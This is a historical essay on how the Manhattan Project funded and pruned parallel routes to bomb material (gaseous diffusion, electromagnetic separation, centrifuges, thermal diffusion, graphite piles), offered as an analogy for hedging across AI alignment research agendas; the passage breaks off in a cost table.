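# The Manhattan Project's parallel routes to fissile material as a model for hedging across alignment agendas

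## What were the routes to bomb material, and why did no one know which would work?

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of it in the summer of 1942. By the end of the war General Leslie Groves, who directed it, had spent about $2.2 billion on production plants, the towns around them and university research. A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction behind the explosion, and at the start of 1942 nobody had made more than traces of it. Physicists had proposed several routes to producing it. All of them looked possible on paper, but none had worked at anything near the scale a bomb would require, and the project paid for several at once.

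Some funders of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what they should, also say they do not know which approach will work. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explained a grant of about £5.6 million to outside researchers by writing that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". The money goes into the Alignment Project, a shared fund for which UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has announced 60 first grantees in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. An alignment agenda is a research programme with its own account of how to make AI systems do what they should. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a yearly catalogue of the field, records each agenda's account under the heading "theory of change". The theory for pragmatic interpretability is that researchers who can partly read a model's internal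 workings can soon build tools that detect hidden goals. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued for pursuing several agendas with different failure modes, so that the conditions that make one fail would not make the others fail. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* makes the comparison with the bomb explicit. The comparison appeals because the wartime project is the standard example of a hedge in research, which is spending that protects against the failure of the option one would otherwise rely on.

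### Two materials that would do

Uranium atoms can split, or fission, when neutrons strike them. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered this in Berlin in December 1938, and within months groups in Paris and New York showed that each fission releases enough new neutrons to make a chain reaction conceivable.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. By March 1940, John Dunning's group at Columbia University had shown that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, using tiny samples that Alfred Nier had separated in Minnesota. Uranium-238 needs fast neutrons to split, and most neutrons that hit it slow down until it absorbs them. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official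 history, that a bomb has to run on fast neutrons because a slow reaction would blow the metal apart before it had gone far. Natural uranium therefore would not work in a bomb, and the bomb makers had to isolate uranium-235.

Raising the share of uranium-235 above its natural level is called enrichment. Chemical reactions are no help because an atom's chemical behaviour depends on its electrons, and uranium-235 and uranium-238 both have 92. Their weights differ by three parts in 238. In uranium hexafluoride, the only suitable gaseous compound then known, six fluorine atoms add the same weight to both isotopes, which reduces the difference to less than one percent. All the enrichment methods of 1942 relied on the small difference in weight.

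Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating uranium isotopes. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it decays in two steps into element 94, plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley identified it in early 1941, and by May they had found that its isotope plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission with slow neutrons. Because plutonium is a different element, ordinary chemistry can separate it from uranium. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, made that point in a 1941 memorandum. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's first public account of the project, quotes the memorandum at length.

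But plutonium-239 first has to be bred. Berkeley had made specks of it with a cyclotron, a particle accelerator built around a large magnet. Making kilograms would require a pile, the 1940s word for a nuclear reactor, in which a steady chain reaction in a large assembly of uranium supplies the neutrons to breed plutonium. When Lawrence wrote his memorandum, nobody had yet run a pile.

### Four ways to enrich uranium

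In gaseous diffusion, uranium hexafluoride seeps through a barrier full of microscopic pores. The lighter molecules move slightly faster and pass through slightly more often, so the gas on the far side is a little richer in uranium-235. Each barrier enriches the gas so little that the step must be repeated thousands of times. Smyth reports that at the end of 1941, one system was estimated to need about 5,000 stages and many acres of barrier to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. By then, single stages in the laboratory had enriched uranium about as much as theory predicted. The main uncertainty was the barrier, which had to withstand a corrosive gas while holding millions of submicroscopic pores per square inch. By November 1942 nickel was the leading candidate, but Gosling records serious doubt that anyone could supply a reliable nickel barrier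 in quantity before the war ended. The project's leaders also expected no enriched uranium from this route until the whole plant was running.

Electromagnetic separation, by contrast, gives a good result at once, but only in minute amounts. A machine puts an electric charge on uranium atoms and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Nier had made his samples this way, but by Gosling's account one such instrument would have taken twenty-seven thousand years to separate a single gram. Lawrence converted a cyclotron into a separator and reported in December 1941 that it could collect a microgram of uranium-235 an hour. At that rate a gram would take about 114 years, still far too slow for a bomb, and it was unclear whether building many larger machines could make up the difference. Most physicists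 in 1941 doubted it, according to Berkeley Lab, the successor to Lawrence's laboratory. When Smyth, a Princeton physicist, raised the idea at the government's Uranium Committee, he heard that others had already looked into it and considered it impossible. A review committee that toured the laboratories in late 1942 still believed that Lawrence could not make enough uranium-235 to matter militarily.

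The centrifuge was the early favourite. A spinning cylinder throws the heavier gas towards the wall, and the lighter gas collects near the axis. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia had separated chlorine isotopes this way in the 1930s. The method needed fewer stages than gaseous diffusion, but the machines were hard to build and run. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, long tubes separated better than short ones but were harder to spin, and at certain speeds vibration could break the machines apart. Beams's experimental centrifuge achieved only 60 percent of the separation that theory predicted.

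Estimates of how many centrifuges a plant would need varied widely. For a kilogram a day, one prediction at the end of 1941 was 22,000 machines, while Harold Urey, who led the work at Columbia, estimated 40,000 to 50,000. Planners then considered a smaller plant, with 6,000 machines producing 100 grams a day, but Beams's results suggested it might need 25,000. By the autumn of 1942 the manufacturer, Westinghouse, was struggling with leaking seals and failures in the motors, shafts and bearings of its full-scale model.

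The physicist Philip Abelson worked on thermal diffusion outside the project. He put liquid uranium hexafluoride in the narrow space between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter isotope tended to gather near the hot wall, and convection carried it upwards. The Navy, which wanted atomic power for submarines, paid for the work. President Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb programme, and the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* says Groves was not up to date on Abelson's progress even in 1944.

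In January 1942 a single one of Abelson's columns separated the isotopes at least as well as the first tests of gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge had. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two science administrators who oversaw uranium research in Washington, read reports on the method that summer and concluded that it would take too long to contribute much. Physicists also understood its theory less well than that of gaseous diffusion. No one knew whether it could produce useful quantities in time, and Groves's organisation gave no direct help to the people trying to find out.

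### Two ways to build a pile

Fission releases fast neutrons, but in natural uranium, uranium-238 absorbs most of them before they can split another nucleus. A pile therefore needs a moderator, a light material that slows the neutrons to speeds at which they readily split uranium-235. At Columbia, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard chose graphite.

A graphite pile would run only if its multiplication factor *k*, the ratio of the new neutrons that fission produces to the neutrons present at the start, was at least one. If 100 neutrons give rise to 105, *k* is 1.05 and the reaction grows, but if they give rise to only 99, it dies away. In the autumn of 1941 Fermi reported a *k* of about 0.87. His colleagues agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise it, but none could be certain that it would pass one. Impurities such as boron absorb neutrons, and at the end of that year only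 a few grains of good uranium metal existed.

The doubts shrank through 1942 as suppliers delivered purer uranium oxide. Smyth reports that *k* reached about 0.98 in the spring and 1.007 in July, the first value above one. The margin was thin, and the physicists had calculated *k* for an infinitely large pile from measurements on a small one. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team, by then at the University of Chicago, proved that a pile could work by running the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt.

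Even with a running pile, the project still had to make and extract the plutonium. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from his memoirs, Groves recalled that in June 1942 nobody had experimental proof that uranium would convert to plutonium as hoped. This is slightly overstated, since Berkeley had made plutonium with its cyclotron the year before, but it fairly describes what was known about piles. Seaborg's group did not have a pure sample of plutonium until August, and that sample was microscopic. In November a query from British scientists raised such serious doubts about getting plutonium from a pile that Groves and a committee of physicists spent several days satisfying themselves that it would work. DuPont, the chemical company that Groves wanted to build and operate the plant, judged that mass production by 1945 was possible under the best of circumstances but unlikely.

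Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, promised to be a better moderator than graphite because it absorbs almost no neutrons. British physicists were convinced that a fairly small assembly of uranium and heavy water would sustain a chain reaction. But the Allies had only a small stock, which two French physicists had brought to Britain in June 1940 as France fell. The one established source, in Norway, was under German occupation, and Urey's group was still developing a process for large-scale production. Smyth writes that no large quantity was likely for months or years. The Chicago laboratory went ahead with graphite, and the project's leaders continued to consider heavy water in case graphite failed.

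### How much was enough

The planners also had to know how much material to make, but physicists' estimates kept changing. In early 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about five kilograms of pure uranium-235 would form a critical mass, the amount needed to sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee estimated ten kilograms. That November, a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences would say only that the amount could hardly be less than two kilograms or more than a hundred, chiefly because measurements of how uranium-235 captures fast neutrons were so uncertain. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that the amount might well be smaller than earlier predictions. By the autumn a group of theorists under Robert Oppenheimer had decided that a bomb would need about twice as much as estimated six months before.

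On 5 October 1942, less than three weeks after his appointment, Groves toured the Chicago laboratory and asked about fifteen of its senior scientists, including Fermi and Szilard, how much plutonium or uranium-235 a bomb would require. They worked through the calculation and agreed on an answer. When he asked how accurate it was, he expected to hear 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was good to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the correct amount could be anything from 10 to 1,000 pounds. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for somewhere between ten and a thousand guests, and wrote that the uncertainty lasted until shortly before the first test explosion in July 1945.

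A plant making 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, the size that the centrifuge planners had fallen back on, would take twenty days to produce two kilograms, the low end of the Academy's range. It would take about two years and nine months to produce a hundred kilograms, the high end. So even an engineer who knew the exact output of every route could not have known whether any of them would yield a bomb before the war was over.

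### What the physicists knew

The uncertainty was mostly about numerical constants and technology rather than basic science. Published work had set out the main facts of fission by 1940, and Smyth judged that by the end of 1941 physicists understood the general theory of the slow-neutron chain reaction almost completely. A commenter on the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, who argues that the theory of the bomb was considerably further along at the start than the theory of aligned AI, simplifies the unknowns to two: the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which one could separate it. That is a reasonable summary for the uranium routes, although each separation method posed a different engineering problem. It omits the pile, which had not reached a *k* of one by the beginning of 1942, and plutonium. The metal's properties were almost wholly unexplored, and one that nobody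 could properly measure in 1942 upset the bomb designers' plans two years later.

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes historians of the Los Alamos laboratory who describe the uncertainties about uranium-235 and plutonium as complementary. Scientists knew uranium-235 fairly well but found it hard to separate, whereas plutonium was easy to separate but almost unknown. A corroded barrier would not stop a pile, and impure graphite would not harm Lawrence's magnets. But every route depended on the required mass, and all of them would have been late if it had turned out near the top of the Academy's range.

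Experts also disagreed about which method was most promising. American physicists who met in April 1940 placed their highest hopes in the centrifuge. In July 1941 the MAUD committee dismissed the centrifuge, along with the electromagnetic method, thermal diffusion and plutonium, and recommended only gaseous diffusion. Four months later the National Academy's committee judged the centrifuge practical and further advanced than gaseous diffusion. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that Lawrence's electromagnetic work might prove a short cut. That May a review of the whole programme found no front runner, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*.

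## How did the project decide to fund several routes, and how did it drop one?

Nine days before that review, Conant argued in a memo to Bush for funding all five methods that were about to enter "very expensive pilot plant development" (a pilot plant is a small trial version of a factory). All five looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could make some of them six months or a year slower than others, and nobody could predict which. Anyone who discarded one, two or three methods at that point, Conant wrote, might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle, who quotes the memo, dates it 14 May 1942 in one place and 14 April in another. May is almost certainly right, because Bush told Conant that month to collect recommendations on every approach. Lenfle also describes all five methods as ways of separating uranium, but planners were weighing only three of those at the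 time, so the count probably included the graphite and heavy-water piles.

Conant's argument was about speed, and it would hold even if all five methods were certain to work in the end. Roosevelt (1942) had also asked for speed, writing in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* in March that time was "very much of the essence".

### Who decided

Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that ran uranium research until the Army took over. A small group set policy. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) lists its members as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, Conant and Bush himself. A section code-named S-1, which Conant chaired, handled technical questions.

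The leading members of S-1 ran the research they were judging. According to the Department of Energy, Bush had put Urey in charge of diffusion, centrifuges and heavy water, Lawrence in charge of the electromagnetic method and plutonium, and Arthur Compton of the University of Chicago in charge of the chain reaction and weapon theory. The section therefore knew the routes at first hand, and each route had an advocate among its members.

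### Four methods in May

On 23 May 1942 the S-1 leaders met to compare gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method and the pile. The historian James Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, describes two unattractive options. Conant could call for a "Napoleonic" programme to pursue all the methods, costing hundreds of millions of dollars, or he could stake everything on one and perhaps end up with no bomb. The section leaders thought six bombs might be ready by July 1944 but could not agree on which method would produce them. They recommended taking all four through pilot plants and into planning for full production. Gosling says they did this because they could not pick a front runner, at a time when money was readily available.

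Conant also admitted to Bush that unless he gave "a green light on everybody's hopes and ambitions", some disappointed scientists would take their case to the country's leading physicists or to the public. But his main reason for backing several methods was Germany. If several were likely to work, he argued, the Germans would probably find one as well. They might be a year ahead, and he thought a delay of three months could be fatal. He conceded that the case for betting heavily would be much weaker if the military thought a dozen or two bombs would merely supplement other weapons.

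The section leaders hedged their recommendation in the same way. In 1965 the journalist Stephane Groueff showed Conant some of the surviving papers (*James B. Conant's Interview*). Conant remembered nothing of the meeting, but he pointed to the word "if" in the recommendation. He said the leaders had backed the programme if the urgency justified an all-out effort, and only the President could decide whether it did. He also noted that neither he nor General Wilhelm Styer, the Army's representative, had voted. Hershberg treats the bet as effectively Conant's own, and Bush did copy Conant's reasoning word for word into his report to Roosevelt.

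The plan that Roosevelt received in June would cost $85 million. Six months earlier, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Bush had expected the research and pilot plants to cost four or five million. The physicist Cameron Reed writes that the larger sum would pay for a centrifuge plant, a pilot-scale gaseous diffusion plant, an electromagnetic plant, a heavy-water plant, a pile and more basic physics. Bush and his colleagues hoped to cut the four methods to one or at most two within six months, as they explained that December in their *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which the National Security Archive has published. Roosevelt wrote "OK" on Bush's covering letter and, by Hershberg's account, asked only whether Bush had the money.

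### The proposal to back Lawrence alone

Over the summer, no route proved clearly better than the others. In June an S-1 Executive Committee had replaced the old section. Conant chaired it, and the other members were Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, Compton, Lawrence, Urey and the engineer Edgar Murphree. Secrecy rules kept each laboratory from seeing the others' data. Hershberg writes that this left Conant as the only scientist able to compare progress across the whole project.

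Lawrence's group pulled ahead, and the committee briefly considered funding only the electromagnetic method. Conant dissuaded it, according to Gosling. Since May, Conant had held that the project should not abandon any method until it was clearly inferior to the others, and he kept to this despite pleas from the committee and the Army's disbelief at the resources it would take. After visiting Berkeley on 13 September, the committee recommended building an electromagnetic pilot plant and a large section of a full-scale one, but as one route among several.

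Groves, who took over the project that month, agreed. Lenfle quotes Groves's rule from October that, given one good method and one promising one, the project should build both, because "Time was more important than money" and plants took time to build. The routes also used up materials and manpower. Conant told Groueff that the whole project depended on whether Groves could get the top priority rating for these, which meant taking them from other war work. Officials who knew only vaguely what the project was for resented it to the end.

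### Dropping the centrifuge

From 23 September, a new Military Policy Committee oversaw Groves as a kind of board of directors. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate. Styer represented the Army and Admiral William Purnell represented the Navy. Groves was responsible for carrying out the work.

A government report of November 1941, also in the National Security Archive, named the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion as the two methods that seemed "definitely adequate". By the autumn of 1942, Westinghouse's troubles with its model centrifuge had made a pilot plant look impractical in the near future, and on 26 October Conant reported to Bush that the centrifuge had proved the "weakest horse". The Military Policy Committee decided the centrifuge's future on 12 November, and the S-1 Executive Committee ratified its decisions two days later.

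Gosling calls this a cancellation, but the Military Policy Committee's *MPC Minutes* (1942) are worded more mildly, recording that the members would take no action "at this time" towards building a centrifuge plant. By mid-December they reported that they had cut the work to limited scientific research because the centrifuge was less likely to succeed than any other method. Hershberg describes the end as "long and bitter", with repeated attempts to revive the project. Urey's programme, which had included the centrifuge, still had gaseous diffusion as a candidate route.

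Gaseous diffusion was doing little better. The barrier problem remained, and the Columbia group had not yet produced any uranium-235, so the S-1 Executive Committee let work continue only under conditions. The Kellogg Company could go on with its pilot plant as long as its needs for materials did not interfere with the pile or the electromagnetic plant. It could begin engineering a plant of 600 units only after satisfying the committee about the science and Groves about the engineering. The committee also ordered an electromagnetic plant to make at least 100 grams a day and a pile plant to make a kilogram a day, unless the pile turned out to be unfeasible. It ranked gaseous diffusion behind the pile and the electromagnetic plant but ahead of a second pile.

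Gosling reports that the project also decided at the November meetings to skip the pilot stage and take the three remaining methods straight to full scale. This saved time, but the plan in May had been to test each method next in a pilot plant. Without those plants, the project would have to commit the large sums before it could compare the methods in operation.

### The Lewis committee

On 18 November Groves appointed another review committee, this time of engineers who would assess the project as manufacturers. Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it. Murphree fell ill, which left Roger Williams, T. C. Gary and Crawford Greenewalt, all from DuPont, as the other members. The Military Policy Committee had decided six days earlier to bring DuPont into the Chicago work, so three of the four reviewers came from a firm with a prospective stake in the pile.

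Conant had also grown uneasy about Chicago. He had received conflicting estimates of how much impurity plutonium could contain and still work in a weapon, and ordered a review of the Chicago programme. When Compton wrote that this was a time for faith, Conant answered that the project needed works instead, and reminded him of the duty to give honest estimates even when they were discouraging.

The reviewers began in New York on 22 November, spent Thanksgiving in Chicago and reached Berkeley on the 28th, where Lawrence gave them a full evening of presentations. According to a history of the Y-12 plant, which grew out of Lawrence's method, they drafted their report before they were back in Chicago on 2 December. Greenewalt watched Fermi's pile reach a chain reaction that afternoon, too late for the result to play a part in the review. Groves had told DuPont the day before to start designing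 and building the plutonium plant.

Lewis's group started from the output a weapon programme would need, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 15 of plutonium a month. They thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success and would produce the material more certain to explode. They recommended a plant of 4,600 units making a kilogram a day, at about $150 million. They thought the pile might produce material first, though with many uncertainties, and recommended a pilot pile and full-scale piles making 600 grams a day, for about $100 million. They doubted the electromagnetic method. A kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 cells, or separating units, at their present capacity, and the method would be worth reconsidering only if each cell could produce about five times as much. They proposed a $10 million plant of 110 cells to make 100 grams for physicists to measure, which would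 take twenty days at the rate they assumed.

### The December compromise

Lawrence replied that they had exaggerated the difficulties and overlooked recent improvements, and that the method could yield enough uranium-235 for a bomb by July 1944. Unlike the centrifuge's backers, he had a powerful ally in Conant, who argued for the electromagnetic plant when the S-1 Executive Committee discussed the report on 9 December. Murphree wrote from his sickbed to support it. Gosling explains that Conant thought uranium a better prospect for a weapon than plutonium. Conant also valued the fact that each electromagnetic unit would start producing once installed, before the whole plant was complete.

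He won part of the argument the next day. Groves (1942) recorded three decisions on production in the minutes, *Military Policy Committee Meeting*. Groves would arrange for the 4,600-unit diffusion plant. The Chicago method would go forward "full blast". The electromagnetic plant would have 500 tanks, to get some material as early as possible, even in small quantities. The committee's report put that plant's output at 100 grams a day. If a tank was the same unit as one of Lewis's cells, 500 tanks would have made only about 23 grams a day at the capacity Lewis had assumed. In that case, the compromise depended on a gain of more than fourfold, close to the fivefold gain Lewis's group had called "not impossible".

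| Review | How it ranked the routes |
|---|---|
| November 1941 report | Centrifuge and gaseous diffusion ahead, others further from the engineering stage |
| S-1 leaders, 23 May 1942 | No front runner among four |
| Military Policy and S-1 Executive Committees, 12–14 November | Pile and electromagnetic method, then gaseous diffusion; no centrifuge plant |
| Lewis committee, late November | Gaseous diffusion first, then the pile; electromagnetic method for samples only |
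| Military Policy Committee, 10 December | Gaseous diffusion and pile at full scale, electromagnetic method at 500 tanks |

Gaseous diffusion rose from third place to first in under three weeks, although the barrier problem was no closer to being solved. The ranking changed because new reviewers applied a different test. Conant had backed Lawrence because he was looking for the method that would produce something soonest. The engineers wanted a method that could produce 25 kilograms a month, and they gave less weight to the physicists' laboratory results than to the number of machines a factory would need.

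Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 16 December. The estimate for the whole programme was about $400 million, nearly five times the June estimate. The figure rose because the planners now wanted about 25 kilograms of material for each bomb, up from the 5 to 10 they had earlier expected to need, and because they had not eliminated as many methods as they had hoped. In the covering letter, also in the National Security Archive, Bush wrote that one of the four methods had dropped out and that it did not seem possible to discard another safely. The Military Policy Committee saw only a very small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944 and a good chance of it by the middle of 1945. Its members warned that without top priority for materials and staff, the project might not be worth continuing as a wartime effort.

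The pile's ability to produce power was a further argument for it, so the committee asked whether the United States should pursue it even if the war were likely to end before a bomb was ready. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. Gosling puts the sum at $500 million, but the committee's figure was $400 million, which was $85 million already available plus a further $315 million.

### Why thermal diffusion was left out

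Thermal diffusion was not among the four methods that the S-1 leaders compared in May, and it does not appear in the minutes of 12 November or 10 December. Bush and Conant doubted its speed, so Lenfle treats it as a less promising option that the project discarded at the start. But the MAUD committee had dismissed thermal diffusion along with three other methods, which the project still considered and funded.

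Organisation explains more of the difference. Abelson had moved from the Carnegie Institution to the Naval Research Laboratory, outside Bush's agency, and none of the three programme chiefs was in charge of his work on thermal diffusion, so nobody who voted in May had a reason to speak for it. A Navy admiral sat on the Military Policy Committee, but by then only the methods that S-1 had put forward were competing. The planners did know of Abelson, and counted him among their few sources of uranium hexafluoride, which the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion also needed. Conant's rule against dropping a method before it had clearly fallen behind protected only the methods already in the programme, and Groves did not take up thermal diffusion until 1944.

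## What happened to each route, and did the hedge pay?

The programme that Roosevelt approved in December 1942 took electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and the graphite pile straight to factory scale. The Army put the two uranium plants, Y-12 (electromagnetic) and K-25 (gaseous diffusion), at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. DuPont built the plutonium piles at Hanford, Washington. All three routes ran into serious trouble. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and Groves could not be sure that any of the routes would produce a bomb.

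### Three plants in trouble

Lawrence's separators, called calutrons after the University of California, were vacuum tanks between the poles of large magnets. Ninety-six of them made up an oval "racetrack". In January 1943 Groves told the contractors that he wanted the first racetrack running by 1 July and 500 tanks by the end of the year, although Lawrence's group was still changing the tank's design. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets.

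In March the planners added a second stage, so that "Alpha" racetracks would enrich the uranium part of the way and smaller "Beta" racetracks would enrich it the rest of the way. In July Oppenheimer, who now directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimated. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12.

The first racetrack started up that autumn and failed. Tanks leaked and shifted under the pull of the magnets, welds broke, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves arrived on 15 December, shut the racetrack down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer for cleaning. By the end of February 1944 the second racetrack had made only about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 percent. That amount contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, and the original plan had called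 for 100 grams a day. Gosling attributes the breakdowns to the decision to skip the pilot plant. The first four Alpha racetracks did not run together until April, four months late, and the beams in the first Beta racetracks separated the isotopes so poorly that engineers had to redesign them.

Workers began putting up K-25's main building, a U-shape half a mile long, in September 1943, when nobody could yet make an adequate barrier to go inside it. Planners had already decided in late summer that K-25 would enrich uranium only to about 50 percent and pass it to Y-12 for finishing, which let them leave out the upper part of the cascade, the most troublesome section. The rest of the plant still needed an adequate barrier. In early 1944 the only fallback was to make so much barrier that the small share passing inspection would be enough, and Groves ordered a crash programme to do that.

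The piles went better at first. DuPont had insisted on building a small air-cooled pile at Oak Ridge, known as X-10, before the full-scale ones at Hanford. X-10 was effectively a pilot plant, a stage the project kept only for this route. It reached a chain reaction on 4 November 1943 with only half its channels loaded and was making plutonium by the end of the month.

DuPont and the Chicago laboratory also kept several designs open. In late 1942 DuPont's engineers ranked helium first as a coolant for the large piles and ordinary water last. Fermi then found that the multiplication factor *k* was higher than expected, which made water feasible despite the neutrons it absorbs. Crawford Greenewalt, the DuPont engineer who had watched Fermi's first chain reaction, reluctantly switched to water in February 1943 because he feared that the helium compressors would not be ready in time. Hanford's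 weak point in mid-1944 was its fuel. The piles needed uranium slugs sealed in aluminium cans, but many of the cans leaked, and there were not enough good ones to load a pile.

### The crisis of 1944

K-25's barrier problems had begun to affect Y-12. Under the 1943 plan, K-25 would send half-enriched uranium straight to Y-12's Beta racetracks. Without a good barrier, K-25 was expected to enrich uranium only slightly, so the Alpha racetracks would have to process its output first, which meant rebuilding many of their tanks. By the summer even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion since 1941, had given up on it and were urging Groves to build more calutrons. On 4 July he agreed to let Lawrence develop an entirely new calutron with thirty beams. Gosling calls this a gamble, but relying on the existing racetracks might have been riskier.

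The plutonium route failed because of a problem no one could have checked for in 1942. Los Alamos was working mainly on a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. Its designers concentrated on the plutonium version because it was harder, and they expected to adapt it for uranium with minor changes. But uranium that stays in a pile also yields some plutonium-240, an isotope whose nuclei often split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a gun, those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle.

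Seaborg had warned of this, but the plutonium available for early measurements came from the Berkeley cyclotron in tiny amounts. The first samples from the X-10 pile reached Los Alamos in April 1944. According to Lenfle, they fissioned spontaneously five times as often as the cyclotron material, and further tests until July confirmed this. On 17 July the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun.

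This left the project with no proven bomb design that could use plutonium, although Hanford's first pile was nearly complete. The uranium gun was well advanced, but Oak Ridge was producing very little uranium-235. In a revised timetable on 7 August, Groves promised General Marshall a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. He said smaller bombs of a different type might be ready in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. Gosling thinks only the most optimistic people in the project would have made such a forecast.

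Because of the pilot pile, Los Alamos had at least learned of the problem early. Hanford's plutonium did not arrive until February 1945. If the laboratory had learned about plutonium-240 only then, it would have had about six months to find another design before August, instead of nearly thirteen.

### Combining, switching and adding

Lenfle, who studies project management, uses these events to correct the usual theory of parallel funding, in which managers start several routes, wait until they know more, and then pick the best. Lenfle argues that the project followed this pattern only until mid-1944, while its leaders still treated the routes as competitors. To escape the crisis, they then added a route they had passed over, ran rival routes together as one process, and moved people from one line of work to another.

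The added route was thermal diffusion. Oppenheimer suggested it to Groves in 1944, in a letter about Abelson's work for the Navy. Gosling dates the letter to late April, while Lenfle puts the suggestion in June. Abelson was then building a plant of 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Planners had earlier judged thermal diffusion too slow to make bomb material. Oppenheimer proposed it only as a first step, to raise Y-12's output by slightly enriching the uranium before it went in. Each Y-12 calutron could process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in its feed would roughly double the uranium-235 it collected.

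Groves sent a team to Philadelphia and then ordered, in effect, twenty-one copies of Abelson's plant, with 2,142 columns in all. The new plant, S-50, drew its steam from the power station that the Army had built for K-25. The station was almost ready, but K-25 still lacked its barrier. Groves gave the contractor ninety days from 27 September to build the plant. It was still not quite complete that winter, but its finished sections were already producing small amounts of enriched uranium.

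By then K-25 had its barriers and was in its final leak tests. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, worked out a complicated schedule for passing uranium between the plants. In February 1945 the committee in charge of production concluded that the best order would be S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed this. Lenfle writes that combining the methods "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb".

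He explains that the plants could be linked because they all made the same product, uranium enriched in uranium-235, so the output of one could serve as the input of the next. Managers could not link the uranium and plutonium routes this way because they led to different materials and, after July 1944, to different bombs, so the project had to carry both to the end.

Gosling's history supports the main point but makes the change look less sudden. The decision to use K-25 as a feeder for Y-12 dates from late summer 1943, a year before Lenfle's turning point, and Gosling describes it as already part of a strategy of combining methods. The crisis changed which plant fed which and brought in a new one. Lenfle also says that the processes could be combined without modifying production, which is too strong, because Y-12's Alpha tanks had to be rebuilt to accept K-25's output. A common product made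 the combination possible, but joining the plants still took a good deal of engineering work and made them depend on one another.

The chemists who extracted plutonium from spent uranium did something similar on a smaller scale. In 1942, Seaborg and DuPont's Charles Cooper decided to pursue four methods and favoured one that used lanthanum fluoride. When it ran into problems late that year, Seaborg's group was already working on another, based on bismuth phosphate, which became the backup. DuPont chose bismuth phosphate in 1943, although Seaborg saw little difference between the two. Tests at Oak Ridge then showed that bismuth phosphate did not suit the concentration step and that lanthanum fluoride worked well for it. Hanford used bismuth phosphate for extraction, lanthanum fluoride for concentration and a peroxide process for the final purification.

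Since 1943 a small group at Los Alamos had worked on implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of plutonium from all sides. Weapons engineers were far less familiar with implosion than with guns, and the laboratory had treated it as a low-priority backup. In the summer of 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it within two weeks. He also wanted to be able to return to the plutonium gun. On 18 July he wrote to Groves that the measurements were new and their interpretation might not be entirely correct, so the shutdown should allow the laboratory to resume the work at any time in the next month with a delay of no more than a month. That autumn Conant moved as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare to Los Alamos.

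Hanford had another unexpected problem, and neither combining nor switching helped. The first full-scale pile started up just after midnight on 27 September 1944. After about three hours its power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th it had stopped. The next morning it restarted, returned to its earlier level and fell again. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons so strongly that it shuts down the reaction, then decays until the reaction can restart. DuPont's engineers had built in many more fuel tubes than the physicists' design required, which some scientists had criticized as excessive caution. Loading the extra tubes gave the pile enough reactivity to overcome the xenon. A second route could have limited the damage from a failure at Hanford, but spare capacity inside the plant got this route working again.

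### What each route cost and delivered

The costs below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which lists spending by site to the end of 1945 using figures from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. They are in dollars of the time, rounded to the nearest million.

| Route | Worst setback | How the project got past it | Cost | Contribution by August 1945 |
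|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic (Y-12) | Short-circuited magnets, December 1943 | Cleaned coils, better maintenance, richer feed | $478 million | Final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
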